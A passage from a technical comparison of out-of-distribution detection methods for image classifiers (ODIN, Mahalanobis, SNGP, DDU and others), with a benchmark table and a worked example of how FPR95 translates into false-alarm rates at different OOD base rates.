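| GReg+ | Energy margins and a gradient penalty | Outliers | Extra backward pass and clustering / none | −4.1 to −11.7 | FPR95 30.6%, CIFAR-100, DenseNet |
| VOS | Low scores for sampled feature vectors | None | Sampling of features / very small | −0.8 | 87.7 / 90.8 |
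| DUQ | Centroids and a two-sided gradient penalty | None | Nearly 4 times as long / 25% longer | −1.0 | 85.7 / 90.2 |
| SNGP | Spectral normalisation and a Gaussian-process output | None | Small / small | Little reported change | AUROC 86.2%, CIFAR-100 against SVHN, ResNet-50 |
| DDU | Spectral normalisation | None | One more pass over the training set / small | Depends on the bound on the weights | AUROC 89.6%, CIFAR-100 against SVHN, ResNet-50 |
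| ODIN | Nothing | OOD images for tuning | None / one backward and one more forward pass | None | 82.9 / 88.0 |
| Mahalanobis distance | Nothing | OOD images for tuning in the original version | One pass over the training set / small, or a backward pass with the input step | None | 84.2 / 89.7 |
| GradNorm | Nothing | None | None / very small | None | 54.9 / 57.6 |
| GradPCA | Nothing | None | Mean gradient of each class / one gradient per image | None | AUROC 86.0%, CIFAR-100, ResNet-34, six OOD sets |
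| GROOD | Nothing | None | Stored gradients for the training set / nearest-neighbour search | None | 91.2 / 93.8 |

### From a benchmark figure to false alarms

Even a fair comparison doesn't tell an operator how many alarms to expect, because AUROC and FPR95 ignore how often OOD inputs occur. Suppose a detector has an FPR95 of 20%, and one input in 100 is OOD. At the threshold that accepts 95% of familiar inputs, 10,000 inputs divide as follows:

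| Input | Accepted | Flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar (9,900) | 9,405 | 495 |
| OOD (100) | 20 | 80 |

Only 20 of the 9,425 accepted inputs are OOD, or about 0.2%. But 495 of the 575 flagged inputs are familiar, so about 86% of the alarms are false. If one input in ten were OOD, the same detector would give 450 false alarms and 800 correct ones, so 36% of its alarms would be false.

A lower FPR95 barely reduces false alarms, because the threshold rejects 5% of familiar inputs by definition. If 100 of 10,000 inputs were OOD, a detector with an FPR95 of zero would catch all 100 but also raise 495 false alarms, which would be 83% of all its alarms.

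To reduce false alarms, the operator has to lower the threshold and accept more OOD inputs. Suppose the new threshold accepts 99.5% of familiar inputs and the detector catches only 60 of the 100 OOD inputs. About 50 alarms are then false, or 45% of all alarms, and the detector misses twice as many OOD inputs as before. FPR95 doesn't measure how many OOD inputs a detector catches at this threshold, so the detector with the best FPR95 may not be the best choice there.
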